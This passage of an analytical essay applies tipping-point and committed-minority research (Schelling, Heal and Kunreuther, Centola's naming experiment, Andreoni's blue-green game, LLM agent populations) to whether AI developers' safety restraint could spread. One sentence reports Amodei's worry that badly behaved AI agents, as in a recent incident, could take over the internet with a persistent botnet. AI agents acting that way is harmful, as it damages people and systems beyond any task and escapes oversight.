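Restraint has no tipping point in the version with no penalty and no prize. Four companies that restrain together get 4 − 4 = 0 each, the same as if nobody restrained. With a fifth member, each gets 1. Five is therefore the size of the smallest viable coalition, Schelling's term for the smallest group whose members do better by restraining together than if nobody restrained.

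Any one of the five could still leave and get 4 instead of 1, as long as the other four carried on. The members of a viable coalition are better off if they all join than if none do, but something outside these payoffs has to keep them from leaving. Schelling mentions an enforceable contract, coercion and a golden rule.

He also shows that such a coalition can be too large to attract the rest. Suppose there are eight companies and five of them restrain. The three outsiders get 5 each. If all three joined, they would get 8 − 4 = 4 each, so they prefer to stay out even as a group. In an industry of ten, the five outsiders would get 6 each instead of 5 by joining together, and they might form a second coalition. The original members could also threaten to disband unless the others joined. The three outsiders in the industry of eight would rather have 4 than 0, so the threat would work if they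 believed it, but each member would lose the 1 it had gained if the coalition carried it out.

New entrants can also ruin a coalition. In another of Schelling's examples, a harbor clogs when more than 40 ships use it. If 100 owners have one ship each, 90 of them can keep the harbor clear by agreeing to sail only a third of the time. That puts 30 of their ships in the harbor at once, and the other ten owners bring the total to 40. If the fleet grows by a fifth, to 120 ships, every owner has to take part, because a third of 120 is already 40. AI developers that agreed to slow down would have the same problem if a new competitor appeared.

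A group can be viable and still be too small to bring in the others, even when a tipping point exists. Suppose there are eight companies with *s* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the tipping point at six others. If five companies restrain, they get 1 each, so the agreement benefits them. An outsider gets 2.5 and would get only 2 by joining, so it stays out, and a member that left would go from 1 to 2. If all eight restrained, each would get 4 and a deserter would get 3.5, so the norm would sustain itself. A safety agreement among five of the eight could therefore be good for all its signatories and never spread, though its organizers might take the signatures as a sign of momentum.

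### Tipping sets and clubs that trap their members

If restraint is a strategic complement, whether it spreads to everyone can depend on how many actors adopt it first and which ones. Heal and Kunreuther call a group a tipping set if, once its members adopt restraint and stick with it, adopting becomes the best choice for everyone else too.

In a simpler version of Heal and Kunreuther's ten-player example, the old behavior earns everyone 0.5. One player switching is enough to tip the others, because each of them can then earn 1 by switching too. If the old behavior earns 4 instead, five players have to switch first. In the simpler version, the first player to switch loses 0.5 at the start and earns 9 in each later round if all the others follow. They note that this move is rational only over several rounds, since switching alone in a single round is a loss.

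They prove that a tipping set smaller than "everyone but one" exists if each adoption raises the others' gain from adopting by at least some minimum amount and the group is large enough. The group must be large enough for the combined effect of the adoptions to outweigh the most reluctant member's loss. It needs more adopters when a player loses more by adopting alone, and fewer when each adoption has a stronger effect.

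The smallest tipping set consists of the players whose adoption most changes the payoffs of others, at least when each player affects all the others equally. Suppose that restraint by the leading company lowers every non-restrainer's payoff by 2, while restraint by any other company lowers it by 0.5. An outsider that would at first lose 3 by joining no longer loses by joining once the leader and two others have adopted restraint. Without the leader, six others would be needed. The number of signatures alone would not show this difference. The reluctant company in the wide-gap list mattered instead because it would not have joined otherwise. An organizer who can persuade only one company would ideally pick one that is both influential and reluctant, though that company is probably the hardest to persuade.

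Heal and Kunreuther began this research with airline security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In their model, an airline gains more from investing in security when more of the other airlines invest. Safety precautions can therefore be strategic complements even if no one shuns the careless, because carelessness reduces the value of everyone else's precautions.

The mathematics does not require the new behavior to be good for the people who adopt it. Heal and Kunreuther build on economist Avinash Dixit's 2003 paper "Clubs with Entrapment", which shows how people may join a club even though its existence makes them worse off. They suggest the QWERTY keyboard as a possible case. A redesigned layout might let everyone type faster, but a person who learned it alone would have to buy a special keyboard and would not find one elsewhere.

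The earlier example can produce the same trap. Keep the cost at 4 and the penalty at 1, but let restraint have no benefit, so *b* = 0. If all eight companies restrain, each gets −4. A company that left would face penalties from the other seven and get −7, so nobody leaves. If the norm had never existed, each would get 0. With eight companies and the same cost and penalty, the members are trapped whenever *b* is less than 0.5. So the fact that a safety norm sustains itself doesn't prove that it makes anybody safer. People who think that AI safety rules mostly protect established companies could accept this model and conclude that *b* is small.

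### The race to the top

Among frontier developers, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the clearest claim that *s* is large. He shares Karnofsky's hope for a race to the top, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) presents creating one as the company's aim. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains how this is meant to work. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Amodei asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. He writes that other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that people underestimate these pressures because they are decentralized and often implicit.

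Amodei is in a good position to see what happens in hiring, but he has a reason to believe the theory, because it is how he justifies founding a company that builds a technology he considers dangerous. Rivals that become "much more interested" in a practice may not have adopted it. The practices that spread this way may also be the inexpensive ones. A company that keeps losing candidates because it has no published safety policy can write one, but it would need to lose a great many before it gave up a quarter's revenue to win them back.

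The argument also holds only if pressure on holdouts grows as more companies adopt, and hiring may not work like that. Suppose candidates who care about the practice are worth 6 in total to the eight companies. They spread themselves evenly over the companies that have adopted it, or over all eight if none has. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 4, the first adopter gains 5.25 in recruits and comes out 2.25 ahead. The second adopter gets half the candidates and breaks even. A third would get candidates worth 2 and lose 1, so adoption stops at two companies. Here the practice works like a product feature that helps a company stand out and is worth less once others copy it. For the practice to become a norm, lacking it has to become more embarrassing as adoption spreads. This may well happen with published policies, but Amodei's evidence about what happens after a few rejections does not distinguish the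 two patterns.

Amodei acknowledges that the strategy conflicts with itself. It works best for the leading company, which can pull the others along more strongly, but being ahead also speeds up the field. He says it still works to some extent for companies that are behind. In the terms above, a developer has to race to become the company whose restraint has the largest *s*. He believes that Anthropic's record supports the overall strategy and says that the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead. That would be evidence that Anthropic incurred *c*, but not that its rivals followed.

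Amodei's own proposals rely on the race to the top for some steps and not for others. The September essay proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer, and Anthropic committed to admitting them whatever its rivals did. For pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, Amodei said that the industry would have to coordinate and that some of this coordination would need government support. By November he was outlining legislation. He also argued that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. This is plausible if every company waits, because nobody collects *g* and most of *c* disappears, but it leaves open how companies would get there one at a time.

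A less demanding step could help with that. Schelling ends his paper with a choice among three options, in which an intermediate option gets people from the old behavior to the best one and then dies out. Suppose that admitting evaluators leaves a company 0.5 better off than doing nothing, whatever the others do, and that delaying a model has the gain of −3 + *n* from the earlier example. All eight companies then admit evaluators. If candidates and customers count this as full restraint, each company has seven others restraining, and delaying models is now worth 4. The companies move on to delay, which none would have chosen at the start. But if candidates and customers give admitting evaluators only a third of the weight of full restraint, the seven others count as 2.33, delay is worth −0.67, and everyone stops at evaluators. The second case seems more likely, because an evaluator's presence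 does not itself slow anything down. Evaluators could still help by letting companies check whether the others are waiting.

### Models of AI races

Economists have modeled races for a prize since the patent-race papers of the 1970s and 1980s. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) places models of AI races in that tradition and summarizes several of them. In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. A larger prize for arriving first means a company gives up more by waiting, which raises *c*. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) assume that the industry has a fixed pool of resources and find that splitting it among more competitors shifts the pool towards speed. If so, an industry with more companies has more of them to persuade and also puts a larger share of its effort into racing.

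These models do not settle whether *s* is large, and at least one of them leaves it out. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares how people and language models play a racing game, describes a game by Domingos and Han in which two companies choose Safe or Unsafe each round without seeing the other's choice. Unsafe earns more in that round whatever the rival does. Its only downside comes later, from a risk that grows with the number of Unsafe choices and affects only the company in the lead. The version for more than two companies divides each round's benefit among them, and those that choose Safe pay an extra cost. No company in the game loses recruits or customers for being unsafe. If players race, this shows what happens without the incentives for a race to the top, and is not evidence against one.

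An experiment with human players is more informative, because it shows how people respond to a rival even without such penalties. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done. This offers some hope for leading by example, since people who match a rival's unsafe play may also match its safe play. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, which suggests that a careful company with a lead can make its rivals less careful just by being ahead. That would be a further drawback of the strategy that Amodei describes. But participants in a laboratory game have much less at stake than a company does, and no board or government to answer to.

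*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which directly addresses Amodei's September proposal, has a different kind of tipping point. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (pausing) to one (racing at full speed). Development has no direct cost. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or society's preparations, rises at its own steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is above it. In one equilibrium, equally advanced firms both pause up to a certain distance above the threshold and race beyond it. Racing can also be an equilibrium, even when the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can develop.

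Firms presumably race beyond a certain distance because a pause is worthwhile only if safety can catch up soon. If the threshold rises at half the maximum development speed, a gap equal to one year of full-speed work takes two years of pausing to close, and a gap of five years takes ten. In this model, restraint may therefore become harder to start the longer firms put it off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard* also summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), which has the same set-up and may be the same work. In that model, a low risk of disaster sustains perpetual racing, a high risk rules it out, and hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The last result is an argument for evaluators that does not depend on reputation.

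In this model, the frontier is the position of whichever firm is ahead, so one firm's pause does not lower the danger if its rival keeps going. The worked example assumed that every restrainer adds the same benefit, which is probably wrong for pacing. Suppose instead that five companies each gain 5 if all of them wait and nothing if even one races, and that each company gives up 4 by waiting. A company then loses 4 by waiting while any other races, but gains 1 by waiting if the other four already do. Full restraint is stable without penalties, but the first four companies to wait get no benefit until the fifth joins. Schelling makes a similar point about whaling, where restrained ships are no better off, however many there are, if enough others hunt without limit.

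*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats releasing a powerful system as an investment decision that a developer can postpone. It assumes that more research time improves safety, but with diminishing returns, and that each developer weighs this improvement against the advantage of being first. If returns do diminish, a short delay improves safety more per month than a long one. A norm of short delays might then have a tipping point where a norm of long pauses has none, because its *c* is smaller relative to its *b*.

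### Putting numbers on *b*, *c*, *s* and *g*

Amodei gives no figures for the effect of candidates, customers or the media, or for how much Anthropic's success has sped up the field. *Prizes, Shared Hazard* comes closer to quantifying the pressures. It divides a company's reasons for racing into impatience, the part of the danger that falls on others, and the contest with rivals, and calculates the size of each for a calibrated period of rapid AI progress. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not observations of what a company lost by waiting.

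To estimate *s*, one could start with the share of job offers that candidates refuse before and after a rival adopts a practice, and the reasons they give. The estimate would need figures for several adopters, because the first could have a large effect and the next no further effect. Estimating *g* requires knowing how much business rivals gained when a company held back a finished model, and estimating *c* requires knowing how much that company lost. Companies have most of this information but little reason to publish it.

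The benefit *b* is harder to estimate. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents as badly behaved as those in a recent incident, but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even if that figure is right, *b* also depends on how much one company's delay reduces the chance of such an event while the others continue, and on how much of the damage that company would have suffered.

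## Committed minorities in experiments on conventions

Nobody has measured what AI companies gain or lose by holding back, but researchers can set the payoffs in an experiment. In one line of experiments, people earn money by matching one another, and the researchers plant a committed minority, a subgroup that keeps to a new behavior whatever the others do. The critical mass is the smallest committed minority that can get everyone else to switch. The best-known figure, 25%, comes from an online experiment in which people typed names for a picture of a face.

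### The naming game

The experiment builds on a model called the naming game, which shows how people can come to share a word without anyone organizing them. A group has to name an object that nobody has a name for at first. At each step two people meet at random, one as speaker and the other as listener. The speaker says one of the names he knows, chosen at random, or makes one up if he knows none. If the listener already knows that name, both keep it and forget all others. If she doesn't, she adds it to her list. After enough meetings the whole group uses one name.

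In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011), Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues asked what happens when such a group has already settled on a name and a few members refuse to use it. Their version has only two names, and everyone starts with the old one except the committed minority, who always say the new one.

An ordinary member who hears the new name for the first time then knows both names. If she is the listener in her next conversation, she keeps the name she hears and forgets the other. If she is the speaker, she says either name with equal probability, and if the listener knows that name, both of them keep only that one. While nearly everybody else still uses the old name, her chance of ending up with the new one is about equal to the committed share of the group. With a committed minority of 5%, roughly 19 of every 20 people who learn the new name soon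 drop it.

People who know both names help the minority, because they say the new one half the time. A larger minority creates more of these people, and they create others. The old name can only just survive when 9.8% of the group is committed to the new one. At that point, about 65% of the group know only the old name, 16% know both, and 10% have adopted the new one without being committed to it. If the minority is any larger, the old name disappears. Xie and colleagues calculated the critical value as 9.789%, the source of the 10% figure that later papers cite.

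In a finite group, even a tiny minority eventually wins, because universal use of the new name is the only state the group cannot leave. The time this takes grows exponentially with group size when the minority is below the critical value, but only logarithmically when it is above. A minority of 5% would take practically forever to win in a population of millions, but in a small group a run of lucky meetings might be enough.

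Small changes to the rules move the threshold. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) reports that it falls to about 7% if only the listener updates her list after a meeting. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports that it can lie between 10% and 40% if people differ in how strongly they are committed.

Xie and colleagues intended their model for cases where people can easily change their opinions. They thought that threshold models like Granovetter's, in which people who adopt a behavior stick with it, were better suited to innovations that require an investment. They also observed that the American civil rights movement started shortly after African Americans passed 10% of the population. This is weak support for the model, because the 10% in the model are people committed to an opinion that nobody else holds yet, and a census figure doesn't show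 how many such people there were.

### Ten cents for a matching name

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, tried this with 194 people recruited on the web and assigned to ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a face. In each round the software paired members at random, and each partner typed a name for the face without seeing the other's choice. Each partner gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they differed, though nobody's total could fall below zero. The partners then saw each other's choices. Participants did not know how many people were in their group or whether they had met a given partner before.

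Every group soon agreed on a name. According to the supplement by Centola and colleagues, this first phase ended when at most two participants were still typing something else. The researchers had placed confederates in each group, people who acted on their instructions. The confederates usually typed nothing during the first phase, but in two trials they helped the group converge faster. Once the group had its convention, the confederates all began typing one alternative name, such as "Mary", and typed it until the end. The researchers chose names that had often become the convention in earlier experiments, so that the new name would be no odder than the old one.

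The ten groups formed five pairs, and the two groups in each pair were the same size. One had a committed minority of less than 25%, and the other had one of 25% to 31%. In the groups with the smaller minorities, a few people tried the new name and went back to the old one, and by the final round an average of 6% of the uncommitted members were using it. Where the minority was 25% to 27%, the share using it was between 72% and 100%, and where the minority was 31%, all of the uncommitted members were using it. In one pair, the group where the new name caught on had just one more confederate than the group where it failed.

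That pair looks like a real case of Granovetter's square, where replacing one person stops a riot. But the two groups had different members, who met in a different random order, so part of the difference could be luck. The evidence for a tipping point is the consistent difference across all five pairs. A rank test on the ten groups gave *P* = .01, about the lowest value such a test can give with five groups on each side.

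The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so from the data alone, the tipping point could be anywhere between the two. The groups were too small for greater precision, because one person made up 3 to 5 percentage points. In a group of 20, for example, a minority can be 20% or 25% but not anything in between.

The failures also show that slow adoption is a poor guide to how close a minority is to succeeding. A minority one person short of success won hardly any more followers than one with no chance of success would have.

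### Why a quarter is enough

Centola and colleagues' more precise figure, 24.3% for large populations, comes from a model in which each person remembers the last *M* names that partners used and types the most frequent one. Before running this experiment, the researchers estimated *M* from earlier ones on the same website. They then chose minority sizes on either side of the predicted tipping point, so the results could have contradicted the prediction. With a memory of about 12 meetings, the model correctly predicted about 80% of participants' choices.

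When both names pay the same, someone who knew what everyone else was typing would have a reason to switch only if more than half of them used the new name. This is why the harbor with a penalty of 2 tips at one half. But participants saw only one partner at a time, and a person's last 12 partners may be unrepresentative of the group, so a quarter of the group can be enough to overturn a convention.

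Suppose that a quarter of a large group always types the new name and everyone else still types the old one. The chance that at least 7 of someone's last 12 partners used the new name is about 1.4%. The few people who experience this switch, which makes the new name slightly more common and the next switch slightly more likely. If the committed minority is a fifth of the group, the chance is only 0.4%, and most people who switch return to the old name before others can join them.

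The fewer meetings people remember, the more likely those meetings are to be unrepresentative of the group. If people remember only five meetings and a quarter of the group is committed, there is about a 10% chance that most of the partners they remember used the new name. In the simulations by Centola and colleagues, a committed minority of a little over 10% was enough when people remembered four meetings, but 40% was needed when they remembered 100. If memory works this way outside the laboratory, a convention that people have long followed should be harder to overturn than a recent one.

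The researchers also simulated names with unequal rewards. A person who has recently met the new name 40% of the time and the old one 60%, but earns twice as much for matching on the new one, expects a reward of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 from the new name and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from the old. She therefore switches even though the new name is less common. In that case a minority of less than 10% was enough to change the convention. A minority could still succeed when the old name paid twice as much, and Centola and colleagues describe the extra numbers it would need as marginal. Real people may not give up a favorite as easily as simulated ones.

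### The limits of the 25% figure

Centola and colleagues write that the 25% critical mass "is not expected to be a universal value" but will probably change with the setting. They acknowledge that people outside a laboratory could resist change because they have emotional ties to established behavior.

*Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) describes widely varying estimates of critical mass from other kinds of research. Studies of women in corporate leadership proposed 30%, and related work suggested close to 40%, while an analysis of changes in English and Spanish usage found that committed minorities of 0.3% could prevail. These numbers measure different things. The share of women in a boardroom, for example, is different from the share of its members who insist on a new convention.

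The literature now often puts the critical mass at 20% to 30%. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, attribute this range largely to work by Centola and his co-authors, so its frequent appearance does not mean that many independent teams have confirmed it.

In simulations by Shymanski and colleagues, simulated people in a network copy whichever behavior has been more common among their neighbors, while committed members move from place to place. In many versions of the model, the minority always won if the simulation ran long enough, so the researchers studied how long it took. The size of a critical mass may therefore depend on when researchers end the trial. The experimental trials lasted an average of 45 rounds per person. In the model by Centola and colleagues, a minority of 25% to 30% may not convert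 a group of 1,000 people in that time, although nearly every minority above the tipping point succeeds within 100 rounds. A company that reviews its safety policy twice a year would need more than 20 years to make 45 decisions.

The reward structure is probably the most important limitation in applying these experiments to restraint norms. While a quarter of a large group uses the new name, someone who keeps the old one matches three-quarters of the time and earns an average of 5 cents a round, and someone who uses the new name loses an average of 5 cents. Once everybody has switched, each person earns 10 cents a round, as they did before the confederates started. Switching therefore costs players money only during the transition, whereas a fishing boat that holds back continues to lose its extra catch after the norm has spread.

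All ten groups also did the same task on the same website. The experiment is good evidence that a convention can have a tipping point, because the researchers controlled the size of the minority and kept everything else much the same. It is much weaker evidence of where the tipping point would be for another group with different stakes.

### Meetings of more than two

People often discuss what to do in groups, and AI companies meet at summits and in industry bodies. Iacopini and colleagues adapted the naming game to group discussions. One member of a group says a name. If all the listeners already know it, the group agrees on it with a certain probability. When they agree, everyone present forgets all other names. Otherwise they keep the names they have, and anyone who did not know the name adds it to their list.

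Iacopini and colleagues simulated a population with one committed member, or 0.3% of the total, using records of who met whom at a French high school with 327 people. When groups that could agree did so about a third of the time, that one person converted the entire school in about 95% of the simulations. When groups always agreed if they could, as in the original game, the new name did not spread.

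Reluctance to change therefore helped the minority, because reluctance in this model means being slow to forget a name, and people are as slow to forget the new name as the old one. In the original game, someone who has just learned the new name usually loses it at the next meeting. If she keeps both names for longer, she has more chances to pass the new one on. But when groups agreed even less often, many people went on knowing both names and neither won.

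A committed minority of 1% or 3% won under a wider range of conditions when people met in pairs or in groups of 40 than when they met in groups of five. A larger group is more likely to include a listener who doesn't yet know the new name, but each agreement converts more people at once. The first effect is stronger in groups of moderate size, and the second in very large ones.

Iacopini and colleagues point out that these results come from a single theoretical model. The results also depend on people being able to know two names without any disadvantage. A company can know about two policies on releasing dangerous models, but it has to either release a given model or hold it back. A single determined company is therefore much less likely to convert an industry than a single student is to convert the simulated school, even if the other companies are willing to listen.

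### Populations of language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, also ran the naming game with groups of 24 or more AI agents, all copies of the same language model. In each meeting, two agents chose a name without seeing the other's choice. They gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent received a record of its last few meetings but was not told that it belonged to a group.

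Agents with no history, choosing between the names Q and M, picked each about half the time. Yet when groups of agents running Meta's Llama 3 started from scratch, all 40 groups settled on M. Ashery and colleagues traced a similar bias in Llama 3.1 to the way agents reacted to mixed experiences. An agent that had failed to match twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. A small asymmetry like this grows as agents react to one another, and testing an agent without any history would not reveal it.

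Ashery and colleagues then started with groups that had already agreed on one letter and added committed agents who always played the other. They called M the strong name, because groups tended to choose it, and Q the weak one.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
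| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, come close to the human result, but this may be a coincidence, since other figures in the table range from zero to two-thirds. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents. In groups of Llama 2 agents, overturning M required a large committed majority. Each figure comes from ten runs, or three for Llama 3. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

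In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the critical mass for many more pairs of names, using four other models. Every name again earned the same reward, but the critical mass could depend heavily on which name the group already used. In one pair, for agents based on a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% could move the group from the first name to the second, while the reverse change took more than 63%. Another pair was nearly balanced, at 21% in one direction and 29% in the other. Flint and colleagues calculated these figures for large populations with a mathematical approximation and checked them against simulations.

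If people have similar hidden preferences between options that pay the same, the critical mass needed to switch a group from one option to another is a poor guide to the one needed to switch it back. A group might adopt a norm easily and abandon it only with difficulty, or the reverse. Centola and colleagues tried to make the names in their experiment comparable, but they did not test whether the groups would have switched back as easily.

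Flint and colleagues also varied the number of agents. In small populations, the critical mass could differ substantially from run to run. As populations grew, it rose or fell, depending on the model and the pair of names, and then settled at a stable value. Agents in a small population keep meeting the same few others, so their memories are similar and a few chance choices can affect them all. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) had also found that such populations behave predictably only above a certain size. Centola and colleagues, by contrast, found that population size made little difference in their model of human choices, apart from some uncertainty in groups of fewer than 1,000.

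Language models playing a letter game are a poor stand-in for companies with boards and investors. Still, the effect of small numbers does not seem limited to language models, since Macy and Evtushenko's simulated groups of ten were also much harder to predict than larger ones. This research is also less independent than the number of papers suggests, because the physicist Andrea Baronchelli is a co-author of the 2018 experiment, the model of group meetings, and the papers by Ashery and Flint and their colleagues.

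### Applying this to a handful of companies

A frontier developer reads its rivals' announcements and usually knows exactly which of them have made a given commitment. It therefore doesn't have the unrepresentative experiences, produced by random meetings with one other member at a time, that allow a quarter of a group to succeed. Suppose that five companies care only about matching one another. If two commit to a new practice, each of the other three sees two rivals using it and two not using it, so it has no reason to switch. If three commit, each of the remaining two sees three of its four rivals using the practice, so it switches. The critical mass is then three of the five companies, or 60%, although the 25% figure would suggest that two were enough.

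Unlike participants in the naming experiment, companies can talk to one another and switch together, like the people in Chwe's example. Two companies might succeed after all if they persuaded the other three that a switch was coming. Companies would also know who had made the commitment and could judge whether it was sincere, whereas participants did not know that a committed minority existed. This could make the minority more or less effective, depending on what the companies concluded. So the tipping point for a few companies may be above or below 25%, and we cannot tell which by counting early adopters.

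The confederates kept typing "Mary" because the researchers had told them to, and losing nearly every round at first did not matter to them. A company in a committed minority, by contrast, has to bear its own losses. Many promises make an exception for such losses. A company that says it will hold back unless a rival pulls ahead may be making a sensible promise, but it is not committed in the sense used here, because it plans to return to the old behavior when the minority most needs it to stay. Counting it in the minority would overstate the minority's size.

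Some safety practices resemble the names for a face in these experiments. For example, companies might be choosing between two workable formats for reporting the dangerous capabilities of their models. If outside experts want to compare the reports, each company may prefer the format that the others use. A few determined companies could plausibly get the rest to adopt their format, especially if they began before the others had formed habits. The evidence from conventions is most useful in cases like this, although the stakes are also lower.

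Delaying a profitable model is different from agreeing on a name in the naming game. As in the overfishing example, a committed minority of any size would convert nobody unless there were a penalty for carrying on. With a penalty, the tipping point would depend on its size, which has no counterpart in the naming game. Other experimenters have charged people for leaving an old norm, which is closer to the position of a company whose rivals are still racing.

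## Experiments where leaving the old norm costs something

In the naming experiment, a participant who switched names early lost a few cents a round. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020), the first person to leave a norm lost almost two dollars a round. The participants were 1,020 students in San Diego, divided into 54 groups. Members' preferences drifted during the experiment until nearly everyone wanted a different norm from the one their group had.

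### Blue or green

Most groups had 20 members. In each of 31 rounds, members met in random pairs and each chose blue or green. *Social Change and the Conformity Trap* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2017), an earlier draft, gives the payoffs. A member earned 30 points for choosing the color she preferred and 20 for the other color. If partners chose different colors, each lost 4 points for every group member whose color differed from her own. In a group of 20, a member who alone chose green therefore lost 19 × 4 = 76 points, while her blue partner lost 4. Each point was worth three cents.

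Everybody preferred blue at first, and every group settled on it. From the second round on, each member who still preferred blue had a 10% chance per round of coming to prefer green, and nobody changed back. On average, most members preferred green by round 8, 81% by round 17 and 96% by the last round. The members knew these odds from the start, so nobody had reason to think that most of the group still liked blue. Kuran's explanation for why unpopular arrangements last, that people hide what they want, therefore does not apply here.

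A member who prefers green earns 30 − 76 = −46 points if she alone chooses it, compared with 20 if she chooses blue. If eight of the other 19 members choose green, she still does slightly better with blue. If nine do, she earns about 9 with green and 3 with blue, so she should switch. The tipping point is therefore 43% of the others. At that point she earns much less with either color than the 20 points she would have earned if everyone had stayed with blue. The whole group earns less while the norm is changing, including members who never wanted the change.

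If *b* is the extra reward for the preferred color and *p* is the penalty for someone who deviates alone, the tipping point is 1/2 − *b*/(2*p*). With *b* at 10 and *p* at 76, it is 43%. The researchers lowered it to 30% in some groups by raising the reward for green, and to 23% in others by cutting the penalty. In most of the remaining groups, they kept it at 43% and changed something else.

| What was different | Tipping point | Groups that changed to green |
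|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Green paid 50 points to those who preferred it | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Penalty of 1 point per person instead of 4 | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on the preferred color in round 14 | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about typical preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Reward for the earliest adopters | 43% | 3 of 6 |
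| Groups of 10 instead of 20 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Immediate feedback on the group's choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

In the baseline groups, up to three members tried green at the same time, but the others did not follow. By the final rounds, almost everyone in those groups was choosing a color that almost nobody preferred.

### What the 96% refers to

Andreoni and colleagues predicted these outcomes with a threshold model. A person's threshold depends on the payoffs and on a belief, γ, which is the number of rounds by which she expects her own switch to bring the group's change forward:

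threshold = 1/2 − (1 + γ)*b*/(2*p*)

γ is the number of rounds by which a person believes she can speed up the change. Someone with a γ of 0 expects to make no difference, and her threshold equals the tipping point. Someone is willing to go first if her threshold is zero or less, which requires a γ of at least 6.6 in the baseline game, 1.5 when green pays 50, and 0.9 when the penalty is lower. The estimated γ averaged 1.73, with a standard deviation of 1.91. If γ is normally distributed, as the estimate assumes, only about one person in 200 would go first in the baseline game, compared with about half when green pays 50 and two-thirds when the penalty is lower. The three or so people who tried green in the baseline groups were bolder than this implies, but there were too few of them to tip their groups.

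In the model's simulations, a group almost always abandons blue if its tipping point is below 35%, and the chance falls quickly to zero above that. The 35% is therefore roughly the highest tipping point that a group can reach without help, not a tipping point itself. The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows of the table. The exception was a group that kept blue despite having a tipping point of 23%.

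That is a good result, because half of these 24 groups changed and always predicting "no change" would have been right only 12 times. The estimates of γ came from the same experiment, but the model still predicted well when Andreoni and colleagues fitted it to half of the conditions and tested it on the others. The 35% figure is less secure, because the researchers fixed no group's tipping point between 30% and 43%, so only groups that set their own penalties could have one in that range.

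The 96% also leaves out 30 groups, all with a tipping point of 43%. With unchanged beliefs, the model predicts that practically none of them would switch, but 16 did. Andreoni and colleagues attribute this to expectations, calculating, for example, that the poll raised γ by 345%. This is plausible, since the poll gave everyone the same moment to switch, but they inferred the new beliefs from how people played. The model predicts the effects of changing payoffs very well, but its account of changing expectations is more of an after-the-fact description.

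Berger, Efferson and Vogt (2021), in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale*, combine the 35% with the 25% from the naming experiment and write that subgroups of 25–35% of the population can establish a new norm in the laboratory. But the 25% is the share of people whom researchers had instructed never to give up, while the 35% is how much support ordinary participants could be expected to build up when each of them was free to go back. The two numbers also don't mark the ends of a natural range, because five of the six groups with a poll got past a tipping point of 43%.

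### Members who set the penalty too high

In one condition, each member chose in every round whether her partner would lose 1, 4 or 7 points per opposing member if their colors differed. The 2017 draft assumed that people who preferred green would choose 1, to make it easier for others to deviate, and predicted a change to green around round 16, but only one group changed.

Among members who were still choosing blue, those who preferred green set an average penalty of 3.12, and those who preferred blue set 2.74. The difference was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that people who wanted change tried to lower the penalties. Penalties also rose over time. By the formula above, an average penalty of 3 puts the tipping point at 41%. Lowering it to 35% would have required three-quarters of the group to choose the lowest penalty and the rest to choose the middle one.

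The researchers give two explanations. A member who has decided to stay with blue for now loses money every time she meets someone who is trying out green, so a high penalty protects her by discouraging such attempts. People who had just paid a large penalty were also particularly likely to raise the one they set for others. In an article for VoxEU, the researchers write that members who liked blue set high penalties at the start, then members who would have preferred green began to do the same, and the old norm survived even when almost nobody wanted it.

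AI companies influence one another's penalties in a similar way. An executive who would welcome a slower industry might still go after the customers of the first company to slow down, because that is profitable while the others are racing. This would raise the cost of going first, but it would not show that the executive opposed the norm. The comparison is loose because the students chose a penalty directly, while a company's treatment of a rival is mostly a by-product of competition.

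### Who went first and what helped

After the main experiment, the students chose among lotteries to show how much risk they would accept, and rated statements such as "I find contradicting others stimulating". Students who accepted more risk and disliked conformity more were more likely to try green before the tipping point. Men and women did not differ significantly in this. Most of these instigators, even in groups that did change, would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue in every round. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that a personal taste for change motivated them.

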